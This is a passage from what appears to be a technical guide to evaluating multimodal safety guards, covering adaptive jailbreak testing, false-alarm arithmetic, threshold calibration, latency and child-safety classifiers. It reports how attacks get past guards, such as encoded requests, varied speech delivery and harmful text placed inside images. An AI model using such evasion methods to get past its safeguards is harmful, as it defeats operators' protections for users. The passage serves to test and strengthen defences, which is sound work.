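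The two scores aren't directly comparable, because 135 of the new prompts are harmful while the public set contains more harmless ones. The paper's prompt counts also don't add up to its stated total. Even so, the published figures imply that the guard caught at least 83% of harmful public prompts and at most 36% of harmful new ones. The guard's familiarity with the public prompts may explain part of this difference, but the new prompts may also be harder.

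### Retesting after updates

An operator should repeat the tests after changing the guard, the main model, the speech recogniser or the OCR software. Fixing one weakness can make another worse, as in the earlier experiment where safety training on images and text made a model less safe on video.

Jia and colleagues found weak evidence of the same problem when they trained LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard's safety examples. The success rate of attacks that split a request between picture and text fell from 20.2% to 1.2%, but the rate for encoded requests rose from 0.7% to 1.1%. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, and the small rise could be due to chance.

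A more capable main model can also create a weakness without any change to the guard. DeepSeek-VL2 gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of encoded requests, but its replies averaged 1.2 out of 5 for following the request. It probably couldn't decode most of them. If an operator replaced it with a model that could, the same requests would become dangerous, and a guard that had always missed them would offer no protection.

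### Letting testers adapt

A fixed test set also fails to account for real users' ability to try again after a refusal. In an adaptive test, people who know how the screen works change their inputs in response to its verdicts. The operator counts a request as missed if any version gets through.

Suppose a guard misses each version of a request with probability m, and a tester tries n versions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is:

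$$P = 1 - (1-m)^n$$

If a guard misses 10% of the disguised versions of a request, an attacker who tries ten versions would get at least one through 65% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure may be lower, but recall on single attempts still overstates the protection.

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of this on ten open models in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. For two kinds of disguise, they tried many versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. They compared Emvo's VoiceSHIELD guard with a defensive prompt, a written instruction telling the main model to watch for harmful requests. The last row shows how often the systems refused harmless requests.

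| Input | No defence | VoiceSHIELD | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Typical jailbreak wording, spoken | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request set in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Changed delivery, many attempts | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Changed recording, many attempts | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
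| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceSHIELD stopped nearly all requests with typical jailbreak wording, but fewer than half of the plain harmful requests that would otherwise have succeeded. This fits its training on attacks against voice agents, and suggests that it reacts more to the wording of an attack than to the harm. It stopped almost none of the requests when testers varied the language, accent, emotion or speed of the speech.

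VoiceSHIELD also blocked at least 13% of the harmless requests, although it had raised almost no false alarms in its makers' own test. The defensive prompt stopped more attacks but caused nearly half the harmless requests to be refused. All the speech in this comparison was synthetic, so the exact rates may differ in a live service.

Few defences have been tested by people who know exactly how they work. Oh and colleagues assume that UniGuard's additions to the prompt stay secret. A stricter test would give testers the pattern and let them design pictures around it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test AEGIS against attacks adapted to it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) proposes such a test for MaskPure, a method that purifies typed prompts by hiding random words and filling them in again.

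*SARSteer* (2025), which describes another defence inside audio-language models, does report adaptive attacks. In one test with 50 samples, their success rate fell from 58% to 10%. But when Liao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-Audio, refusals of harmless spoken requests rose by 41.6 percentage points. They were comparing it with their own defence, so an independent test would be useful, but the result shows why an adaptive test also needs harmless inputs.

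Adaptive tests are hard to compare because testers differ in skill and persistence. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) finds that audio defences have no common evaluation standard. An operator can keep a fixed test for comparing versions and add a round of adaptive testing before each release. The operator should add successful disguises to the next fixed test and keep some of them out of the guard's training data.

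### Harmless inputs in the same form

Every class of disguise needs its own hard benign examples. For words in pictures, these could be photographs of shopping lists and lecture slides. For mixed sound, they could be recordings of people talking over each other at dinner or of someone asking a question while a crime drama plays on television. Encoded requests can be matched with word puzzles, and divided requests with ordinary questions about a picture.

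Liao and colleagues used spoken versions of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and found that AEGIS increased refusals by an average of 6.3 points. The test used only single spoken requests, so it doesn't show whether AEGIS also refuses harmless conversations or recordings with unusual sound. An operator should report recall and the false positive rate separately for each class of input.

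*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, KDD 2026) showed that guards can also be made to flag safe inputs. Altered pictures that look normal could get innocent users' requests blocked and make those users lose trust in the service. In fewer than 4% of tests, these pictures triggered a different guard from the one they targeted, so a second guard could help an operator catch such false flags before acting against a user's account.

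## Measuring errors and setting the threshold

Most prompts in an ordinary product are harmless, so even a screen that rarely makes mistakes can raise more false alarms than true ones. Benchmarks tend to understate this problem because they contain a much larger share of harmful inputs than real traffic does.

### When harmful prompts are rare

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and its screen has 90% recall. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

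| False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the screen treats 99 of every 100 harmless prompts correctly, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $h$ the share of prompts that are harmful, then:

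$$\text{precision} = \frac{r h}{r h + f (1 - h)}$$

For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must be about $r \times h$, which is 0.09% here. The table's figures are optimistic, because a screen that flags fewer harmless prompts will usually catch fewer harmful ones too.

F1 changes just as much. A screen with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but only 15 on the million prompts above. Accuracy is also misleading, since a screen that flags nothing would be 99.9% accurate on this traffic, while the screen with 90% recall would be 99.0% accurate.

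### Adding up the false alarms

A multimodal product may run separate screens for text, pictures and sound, and block a message if any of them flags it. If each flags 1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, the share of harmless messages blocked is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^3 \approx 3\%$$

The combined false positive rate is lower if the screens tend to flag the same harmless messages, but it can't fall below 1%. If their errors are independent, each screen would need a false positive rate of about 0.33% to keep the combined rate near 1%.

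False positives also add up when one screen runs many times. Zhu and colleagues tested image guards on video by taking 16 frames from each clip and counting the clip as flagged if the guard flagged any frame. If its errors were independent, a guard that wrongly flags 1% of frames would flag about 15% of harmless clips. The real figure is probably lower because frames from one clip look alike, but an image guard's false positive rate on single pictures still understates its rate on video.

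*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that checks a reply again after each sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupts 95.0% of harmful answers before they finish, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checks may block many users even when the false-alarm rate per check is low, so an operator should measure false alarms per message or per conversation.

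### AudioGuard at five thresholds

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard at five thresholds, using the same threshold for sounds, voices and spoken content in each test. The table shows its combined score for sound and content labels.

| Threshold | Speech | Sounds without speech | ElevenLabs set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.5% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 80.3% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
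| 0.5 | 83.2% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 85.2% | 83.1% | 80.9% |
| 0.9 | 33.2% | 62.9% | 25.1% | 40.4% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results at 0.1 to too many detections and those at 0.9 to missed detections. That is plausible, but the table doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so an operator can't use it to work out how many harmless recordings AudioGuard would block at 0.3.

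The paper describes the middle thresholds as a stable region, and the average does stay within six points of its peak between 0.3 and 0.7. But on speech, the share of recordings with a wrong label rises by more than that, from 16.8% at a threshold of 0.5 to 25.7% at 0.7.

It is also unclear whether they chose 0.5 by looking at the test results. The scores at 0.5 match those in their main comparison, and they don't mention a separate set of recordings for choosing a threshold. If they picked 0.5 because it did best in this table, the main results are somewhat inflated. The effect is probably small, though, because 0.5 is the usual default and they report only five settings.

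A bigger problem for an operator is that a threshold chosen on a benchmark suits the benchmark's mix of inputs. Suppose that half the inputs in a test are harmful, and that 90% of those with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The odds of harm at that score are 9 to 1. In a product where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of prompts with the same score would be harmful. (This assumes that the harmful and harmless inputs otherwise resemble those in the test.)

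### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

A better approach is to decide how many false alarms the product can tolerate and find the threshold that produces that number. The operator scores a set of harmless prompts that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and sorts the scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. For a calibration set $C$, a scoring function $s$ and a target rate $\alpha$:

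$$\tau = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

A share $1-\alpha$ of the harmless prompts score at or below $Q_{1-\alpha}$. The operator then needs a fresh set of harmless prompts to check the rate, and both sets should come from real users.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors flag harmless prompts when the calibration prompts don't resemble real use. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals to detect jailbreaks, and a simpler one that flags unusual wording. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, based on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, one detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 pairings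 of detector and language model.

With the Dolly threshold, MTK flagged too many real prompts because they tended to score higher than Dolly's. The small calibration set doesn't explain this, since MTK flagged fewer harmless ToxicChat prompts when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold with equally few ToxicChat prompts.

Correcting the threshold reduced both false positives and recall. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 but flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts but caught only 57.0% of the attacks, so much of its apparent recall had come from flagging too many prompts.

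*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a similar failure in a guardrail for AI agents. Its threshold produced no alerts on 192 harmless calibration items for either of two models. On 192 new harmless items with different templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Because the templates and source formats changed together, the experiment can't show which change caused the increase.

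Updating the main model can also make a guard's threshold unsuitable if the guard uses the model's internal signals. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a guard as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A sharp fall may mean that the guard has also started to let harmful prompts through.

### High AUC, low recall

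Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUC, which measures how well its scores rank harmful inputs above harmless ones. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not require a threshold, but an operator still has to set a threshold.

On Llama 3, MTK has a high average AUC of 0.962 over 12 families of jailbreak, but its average recall is 74.2% when Tehabsim and colleagues aim for a 5% false positive rate and 17.4% when they aim for 1%. None of the four internal detectors averages more than 41.6% recall at the 1% target on any model.

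This can happen because a strict threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. If a family of attacks scores above 94% of harmless prompts but just below the top 5%, its AUC is high, but a detector set to a 5% false positive rate misses all of it. Something close to this happened with one family on Llama 2, where MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

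These text detectors were tested against published attacks, so their exact figures don't carry over to speech or pictures. The same arithmetic still applies to the MuTox classifier, which reached AUCs of 0.63 and 0.75 on English speech and transcripts. An operator can't tell from either AUC how much toxic speech the classifier would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

### Guards that leave no room to adjust

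Some guards do not offer an adjustable threshold. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for a local language setting, notes that guards built on language models typically output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", with the cut-off fixed in advance. A developer can calculate a score from the probabilities of those words, as Shieldstral does with "yes" and "no".

This works less well for a guard that reasons before it answers. Na examined the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. The guard's written reasoning almost always settles the verdict before it is scored, so even wrong verdicts get extreme scores. If more than 1% of harmless inputs score 1, no threshold can bring the false positive rate down to 1% without also missing the harmful inputs that score 1. At that false positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

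ResponseGuard gives a label without reasoning, and its scores spread out more evenly. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. But Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at the same 1% rate, so the comparison shows that its threshold can be adjusted but doesn't show how much harm it would catch at a strict setting.

Before adopting a guard, an operator can run it on a few thousand harmless prompts and look at the scores. If nearly all of them are 0 or 1, changing the threshold will barely change the false positive rate.

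### Training and testing on the same datasets

Zhu and colleagues train GuardReasoner-Omni partly on data from Jailbreak-AudioBench and MuTox, and they also use both datasets to test it. The overlap extends well beyond audio, since 12 of the 24 test sets for prompts come from datasets that also supplied training data. Those 12 sets contain about 60% of the test prompts.

This doesn't mean that the guard trained on the test questions, because such datasets usually have separate training and test portions, and using both is normal. But the two portions share the same sources, style and labelling rules, so the guard can learn what a particular team of labellers counts as harmful. A new operator's users and policy will differ from those behind all of these datasets.

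The text results show how this may affect scores. The table compares F1 for GuardReasoner-Omni 3B and the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni-30B.

| Text test set | Same dataset used in training? | Qwen3-Omni-30B | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 68.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | Yes | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| Aegis2.0 | Yes | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| HarmBench | No | 82.8 | 97.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 76.6 | 75.7 |
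| XSTest | No | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| SorryBench | No | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| OR-Bench | No | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 100.0 | 98.5 |

On all three datasets the guard trained on, it leads the general model by 6 to 11 points. On the other six, it leads clearly only on HarmBench. This suggests that familiar data helps the guard but doesn't prove it, because several of those six left little room for improvement and the two models also differ in size and generation. On images, the guard scores 92.4 on HoliSafe against the general model's 55.2. HoliSafe isn't among the guard's training sources, so familiar data can't explain that lead.

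### Tests that separate nothing

No guard can show a meaningful improvement on Jailbreak-AudioBench, because the general-purpose model already scores 99.8 without any training as a guard. GuardReasoner-Omni 3B scores 100. These are the scores we would expect if all 1,000 recordings were harmful and the general-purpose model missed four of them.

Easy tests also inflate averages. GuardReasoner-Omni 3B averages 85.9 on audio, but that includes three test sets on which it scores above 98 and the general model scores above 94. On the other two, Nemotron and MuTox, its weighted average is 67.0 and the general model's is 64.8.

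A screen can also score well by flagging everything. If a share $h$ of the items is harmful, its score is then:

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1 + h}$$

A guard that flags every item gets an F1 score of 100 when all the items are harmful, 67 when half are, and 18 when a tenth are. Anyone publishing an F1 score could print this figure beside it, along with the score of an untrained general-purpose model. Readers would then see how much of the score a guard could get without telling harmful inputs from harmless ones.

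### The guard's share of the refusals

Many evaluators count only how often the whole system gives a harmful answer and attribute the result to the guard, even though the main model refuses some requests itself.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guard's blocks from the main model's refusals. When their guard blocks a prompt, the software returns a fixed sentence and never calls the main model. The researchers counted exact copies of that sentence as the guard's blocks and used another language model to identify the main model's refusals among the remaining replies. The guard's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

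In one test, WildGuard, which takes only text, screened inputs to two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. In two of the three settings below, the request was encoded.

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in the picture | 0 | All of them | 0% |
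| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded one | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A guard in actual use can face the first two situations but not the third, because a real attacker doesn't supply a plain version of an encoded request. When the researchers gave the guard that plain version, 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25 to 48% when it had only the encoded request.

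One widely used benchmark stores the plain request next to the version that the attacker sends, so test software can easily pass the wrong one to the guard without the evaluator noticing. Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in four other sets of published test code. They found the same risk in how the code stores prompts, but no published scores that had been inflated as a result, so there is no evidence yet that the error is widespread.

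Several controls support the paper's reading of the 0% result. A separate test, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the main model, moved 100 unencoded harmful requests from the text field to the picture. WildGuard's blocks fell from 100 to 0 and Llama Guard 3's from 81 to 0, while GuardReasoner-VL, which also takes images, blocked 99 either way. The two text guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests written in pictures. They gave the same answer for all 300 pictures because they never received any of them.

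Unless refusals by the guard and by the model are counted separately, a useless guard can look nearly as good as a working one. When the request was in the image and the guard was screening inputs for InternVL3-8B, the system refused 100 of 100 requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 of 100 with a text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of the 100 itself, but the text-only guard blocked none of the 91. The difference is clearer with Pixtral-12B, a less cautious model, which gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests with no guard, 2% with GuardReasoner-VL, and 59 to 61% with the text-only guards.

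### Blocks that change nothing

The guard's share still doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents, since it may block prompts that the main model would have refused anyway. Measuring the harm prevented requires running the same prompts without the guard. Zhang and colleagues did this for the encoded requests, using two kinds of encoding for each model.

| Main model and encoding | Guard's blocks | Successful attacks, no guard | Successful attacks, with guard |
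|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first encoding | 28 | 57 | 48 |
| InternVL3-8B, second encoding | 30 | 39 | 25 |
| Pixtral-12B, first encoding | 28 | 60 | 44 |
| Pixtral-12B, second encoding | 30 | 51 | 31 |

WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 prompts in each condition, but successful attacks fell by only 9 to 20. Many of the blocked attacks would have failed without it. With samples this small, these differences are imprecise, and the smallest may be due to chance.

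The same split is useful for harmless prompts. *ConceptGuard* (2025) defines four rates: how often the guard blocks unsafe and safe prompts, and how often the main model refuses each kind by itself. If users complain about needless refusals, the operator can use these rates to decide whether to adjust the guard's threshold or look at the main model.

### A minimum report

The most useful single figure for a screen is its recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Anyone who publishes this figure should also say which harmless inputs they used to set the threshold and what false positive rate they then measured on new harmless inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend similar reporting for jailbreak detectors, with recall given separately for each family of attack.

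Recall should also be reported separately for each medium. ResponseGuard's average precision is 81.7% on text and 67.7% on images, while its recall drops only from 87.1% to 81.9%. Na infers from this that the guard flags too many images. That is probably right, but precision also depends on the share of harmful items in each test, so confirming it would require false positive rates.

Languages need separate figures for a similar reason. If half the Hindi examples are harmful, TextGuard's F1 of 56.2 in that language could mean 40% recall with a false positive rate of 2%, or 56% recall with a false positive rate of 44%. In the first case, lowering the threshold for Hindi might be enough. In the second, the classifier is barely better than guessing, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

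Roblox comes closest to this kind of report, giving recall at a 1% false positive rate for each language its voice classifier covers. A full report would also give recall for each type of harm, because good recall on insults can hide poor recall on threats or sexual messages to children. If the model behind the screen also refuses some requests, the report should show what the screen itself blocked and the results without the screen.

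All of these figures are reliable only if they are based on enough examples. If a screen catches 90 of 100 harmful inputs in one category, its true recall could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. Measuring the false alarm rate takes more data because false alarms are rarer. SALMONN-Guard raised none on 400 harmless recordings, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, or 7,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless inputs without a single flag for each medium and language reported separately.

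## Running the screen in a live product

A voice product has less time for screening than a text product, because even a one-second pause is noticeable in conversation. The operator also has to decide what happens to a flagged message, who reviews it and how long to keep the recording.

### How long the screens take

In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at the fastest, which is close to how quickly people respond to each other. Most audio screens take longer than that just to classify the input.

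| Screen | Time per recording | Where the developers timed it |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceSHIELD-Small | 45–60 ms | Fast graphics card |
| VoiceSHIELD-Small | 90–120 ms | Mid-range graphics card |
| VoiceSHIELD-Small | 250–300 ms | Apple M2 Pro, without a graphics card |
| AudioGuard | 1,423 ms | Graphics card in the lab |
| GPT-Audio as judge | 2,542 ms | Remote service |
| Gemini 3 as judge | 3,245 ms | Remote service |

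Local and remote timings aren't directly comparable. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own hardware, while the times for GPT-Audio and Gemini 3 include sending the recording over the internet and getting the answer back. An operator who rented a remote server for AudioGuard would have to add the network delay. The VoiceSHIELD-Small figures come from a different team, which used different recordings.

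Gemma 3 and Audio Flamingo 3 were faster than AudioGuard in its own comparison, at 0.82 and 1.04 seconds, but both averaged close to 50% on the combined accuracy score, against AudioGuard's 87%. VoiceSHIELD-Small is fast enough for conversation on any of the three machines, but in the tests by Feng and colleagues it stopped fewer than half of the plain harmful requests that would otherwise have succeeded.

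### Holding the reply or cutting it off

Suppose a user stops speaking and the main model needs 320 milliseconds to start its reply. The operator can screen the message before passing it to the model, run both at once and hold the reply until the verdict, or let the reply start and cut it off if the guard flags the message. This is what the published timings would mean for each choice:

| Arrangement | Reply starts, with AudioGuard | Reply starts, with Gemini 3 | Speech heard before a cut-off |
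|---|---|---|---|
| Screen first, then run the model | 1.74 s | 3.57 s | None |
| Run both, hold the reply | 1.42 s | 3.25 s | None |
| Run both, cut off if flagged | 0.32 s | 0.32 s | 1.1 s or 2.9 s |

At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 1.1 seconds is about three words and 2.9 seconds is about seven. Few harmful instructions fit into seven words, so cutting off the reply is a reasonable choice for an assistant that answers questions. It suits a children's app less well, because even a few words of sexual speech are a failure there.

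Cutting off the reply doesn't undo a tool call the model has already made. The operator can let the assistant start talking but hold every tool call and any on-screen text until the guard has finished.

### A cheap check first

Operators can also screen in stages, with a fast check on every message and a slow one only on those that the fast check finds suspicious. If the fast check takes $t_1$ seconds, the slow one takes $t_2$, and a share $q$ of messages goes on to the slow one, the average screening time is:

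$$t = t_1 + q \, t_2$$

If every message gets a 50-millisecond check and Gemini 3 judges 5% of them, the average delay is 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.245, or about 0.21 seconds. Users don't notice the delay on 95% of messages, but they wait 3.3 seconds on the other 5%.

Staging the checks reduces false alarms but also recall, because the slow check never receives the messages that the fast one lets through. If the fast check catches 95% of harmful messages and the slow one confirms 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. If the fast check flags 5% of harmless messages and the slow one confirms 10% of those, the final false positive rate is 0.5%. The operator should therefore choose a fast check that misses few harmful messages and set its threshold low. For spoken versions of typed requests, a small text classifier on the transcript would probably be a better fast check than VoiceSHIELD-Small.

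OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes four layers of screening: a check on the text request, a classifier for uploaded images, a combined analysis of the image and text, and a final check on the generated picture. The overview in OpenAI's April card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists all of these except the combined analysis. The addition makes sense because separate checks on an uploaded photograph and an editing request can miss a risk that comes from combining them, such as an ordinary portrait with an innocently worded request that would turn it into something degrading.

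### Screening speech that is still arriving

A guard can start screening before the user stops talking, but a decision based on the first part of a message may be wrong. "How do I get into the house next door without a key" sounds like burglary, but blocking it at that point would be a mistake if the speaker then adds that the neighbour has asked them to feed the cat and the key is locked inside. A guard could also wrongly clear a long request for a bedtime story before the last sentence, which asks for the real dose of the poison in the plot.

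A sensible rule is to treat any verdict reached before the message ends as provisional. An early flag can start the slower check sooner, but the product should block a message only after screening all of it. Distress is an exception, since a product that detects a scream has no reason to wait for the speaker to finish before offering help.

Transcribing during speech also saves time. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that screening a transcript takes 250 to 320 milliseconds, with 180 to 220 for transcription and 50 to 100 for text classification. They argue that classifying the sound is much faster. But if the speech recogniser keeps up with the speaker, most of the transcript is ready when the speaker finishes, and the remaining delay comes mainly from text classification. In that case, speed is a weaker reason to classify the sound than their comparison suggests.

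VoiceSHIELD-Small pads or cuts every recording to 30 seconds, so a check on the first two seconds takes as long as a check on the whole message. On a fast graphics card at 50 milliseconds a check, one card could check about 20 callers once a second. The false alarms would soon add up. In its makers' test, the guard flagged 0.15% of harmless clips. Over a five-minute call with 300 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

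$$1 - (1 - 0.0015)^{300} \approx 36\%$$

This assumes independent errors, and the true figure would be lower because each check covers much of the same speech as the last. Requiring two or three flags in a row before acting would reduce it further but would miss brief harmful phrases.

Newer voice models make it harder to tell when a message ends. OpenAI says GPT-Live decides from moment to moment whether to answer or keep listening. One model handles incoming and outgoing audio together, which avoids the delays of a chain of separate models, as OpenAI explains in its announcement for developers. This design also removes the point where a developer could hold a finished transcript for checking. However, GPT-Live can pass harder work to other models, and a developer could screen the request at that point while the voice model keeps the conversation going.

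### What the providers' tools accept

The moderation tools that AI companies offer to developers mostly cover text and images.

| Tool | Text | Images | Audio | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Yes | Some categories | No | Inputs and replies |
| Mistral's Shieldstral | Yes | Yes | No | Prompts, replies, and both together |
| NVIDIA's image safety check | Yes | Yes | Not described | Inputs or replies |

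Mistral AI's documentation page, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), lists the model as a public preview. It takes text and images, as does Meta's Llama Guard 4. AWS's toxicity detector and Roblox's voice classifier take speech, but their makers designed them for conversations between people, and users ask an assistant for different things.

OpenAI now offers moderation scores in the same request that generates a reply. The main model still writes its answer whatever the scores are, so the developer has to check them before showing it. When a product streams the reply, the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, too late to stop it partway. OpenAI also warns in its current guide that the moderation step can fail and return an error instead of scores. The developer then has to choose between letting the message through unscreened and blocking it. An app for adults might let ordinary questions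 through and block only tool calls, while an app for children should probably block everything until the screen works again.

The inline check covers what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, if these appear in the conversation. It does not cover the tool's name or description, so a developer who connects a third-party tool needs another way to check the description for planted instructions.

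NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data*, a tutorial for its guardrails software, uses a general image-text model as the screen. The model receives the user's message, the picture and a list of 13 unsafe categories, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". In the tutorial's two test examples, the software allows a street scene with a question about the traffic signs, and blocks a picture of a man robbing a car with the question "How can I break into a car like the image shown?"

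The second example shows that blocking works, but it is weak evidence that the screen works on pictures, because a text guard would flag the question without the image. A developer who follows the tutorial should add a case in which only the picture makes the request harmful. The tutorial also uses the same model, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, to judge the message and to answer it. If that model misreads a picture, it may make the same mistake in both roles.

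### Published tests with harmful pictures and speech

Companies publish some results for harmful pictures and speech in the system cards that accompany new models. The benchmark tracker Wizwand, in Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, lists these scores out of 100 for OpenAI models, dated December 2025:

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Illicit content | Attack planning | Self-harm | Erotic content |
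|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| o3 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5, main | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

If a score is the share of safe answers, unsafe answers on illicit content fell from 5.4% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for the main GPT-5 model. But o3 and the thinking version of GPT-5 both scored below GPT-4o on hate. The scores are second-hand and cover older models. They also don't cover harmless pictures, so a model that refused every picture could score just as well.

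OpenAI compared GPT-Live with its previous voice product, Advanced Voice Mode. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the new model did as well or better in nearly all the areas tested, including self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content. It may have done worse in the others. The comparison also doesn't show whether either voice product is as safe as OpenAI's text chat.

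For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it designed to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI counts harmless pictures made in response to these prompts separately from unsafe pictures that the system blocked. This split is useful because it separates the image model's own safety from the screen's effect. OpenAI cautions that the results don't reflect how often such prompts occur in real use.

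Independent tests of current models cover images more than speech. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, on text, images with text, and image generation, but not audio. They say it is unclear whether safety has kept up with ability because testing is fragmented and usually limited to one medium or one kind of threat.

These models keep changing, so the results above may not hold for the newest versions. OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, already lists cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6.

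### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that covers only child sexual abuse material. Companies have long found known images by hash matching, which compares a short digital fingerprint of an upload with those of confirmed abuse images. This method misses new images because they have no fingerprint on file. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI described using hash matching for known images and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, for possible new ones.

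OpenAI's new image classifier scores what a picture shows and separately signals when the image may be AI-generated (Kumari, *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, 2026). Reviewers use the scores to decide what to look at first. In OpenAI's own early tests, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

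OpenAI also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the first result and isn't separate evidence. As a made-up example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision was 10%. The new tool would flag 520 images, including the same 100, for a precision of 19%. Reviewers would have 480 fewer images to check, but about four in five flags would still be wrong.

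Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) includes early users' own results. Reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban, and SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These figures measure different things. The 72% is precision for high-confidence flags only, and the 90% is recall for one type of image. The share of bans depends on invideo AI's rules as well as on the classifier.

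OpenAI insists that people review the results. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report from The Hill, says that individual developers without training in this kind of review won't get access to the tool. They can't use the general moderation model instead, because OpenAI forbids sending it suspected abuse images. A small company that accepts uploads therefore needs a reporting procedure and a trained partner before it launches. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also advises developers to plan for misuse from the earliest stage.

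Operators can't easily test a child-safety classifier themselves, because possessing the images needed is a crime in most countries, so they depend on what its maker publishes. François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that makers of these classifiers published almost nothing about how well their tools worked, and that organisations routinely gave up on the tools because they couldn't evaluate them. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with its classifier is an improvement, with sections on demographic performance and known limitations.

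### What happens after a flag

A flag can lead to action against a message, a user or both, and harsher penalties should require stronger evidence. Blocking one reply delays a harmless user by a few seconds. Closing an account or reporting someone to the police can do lasting damage, so a person should check the evidence first.

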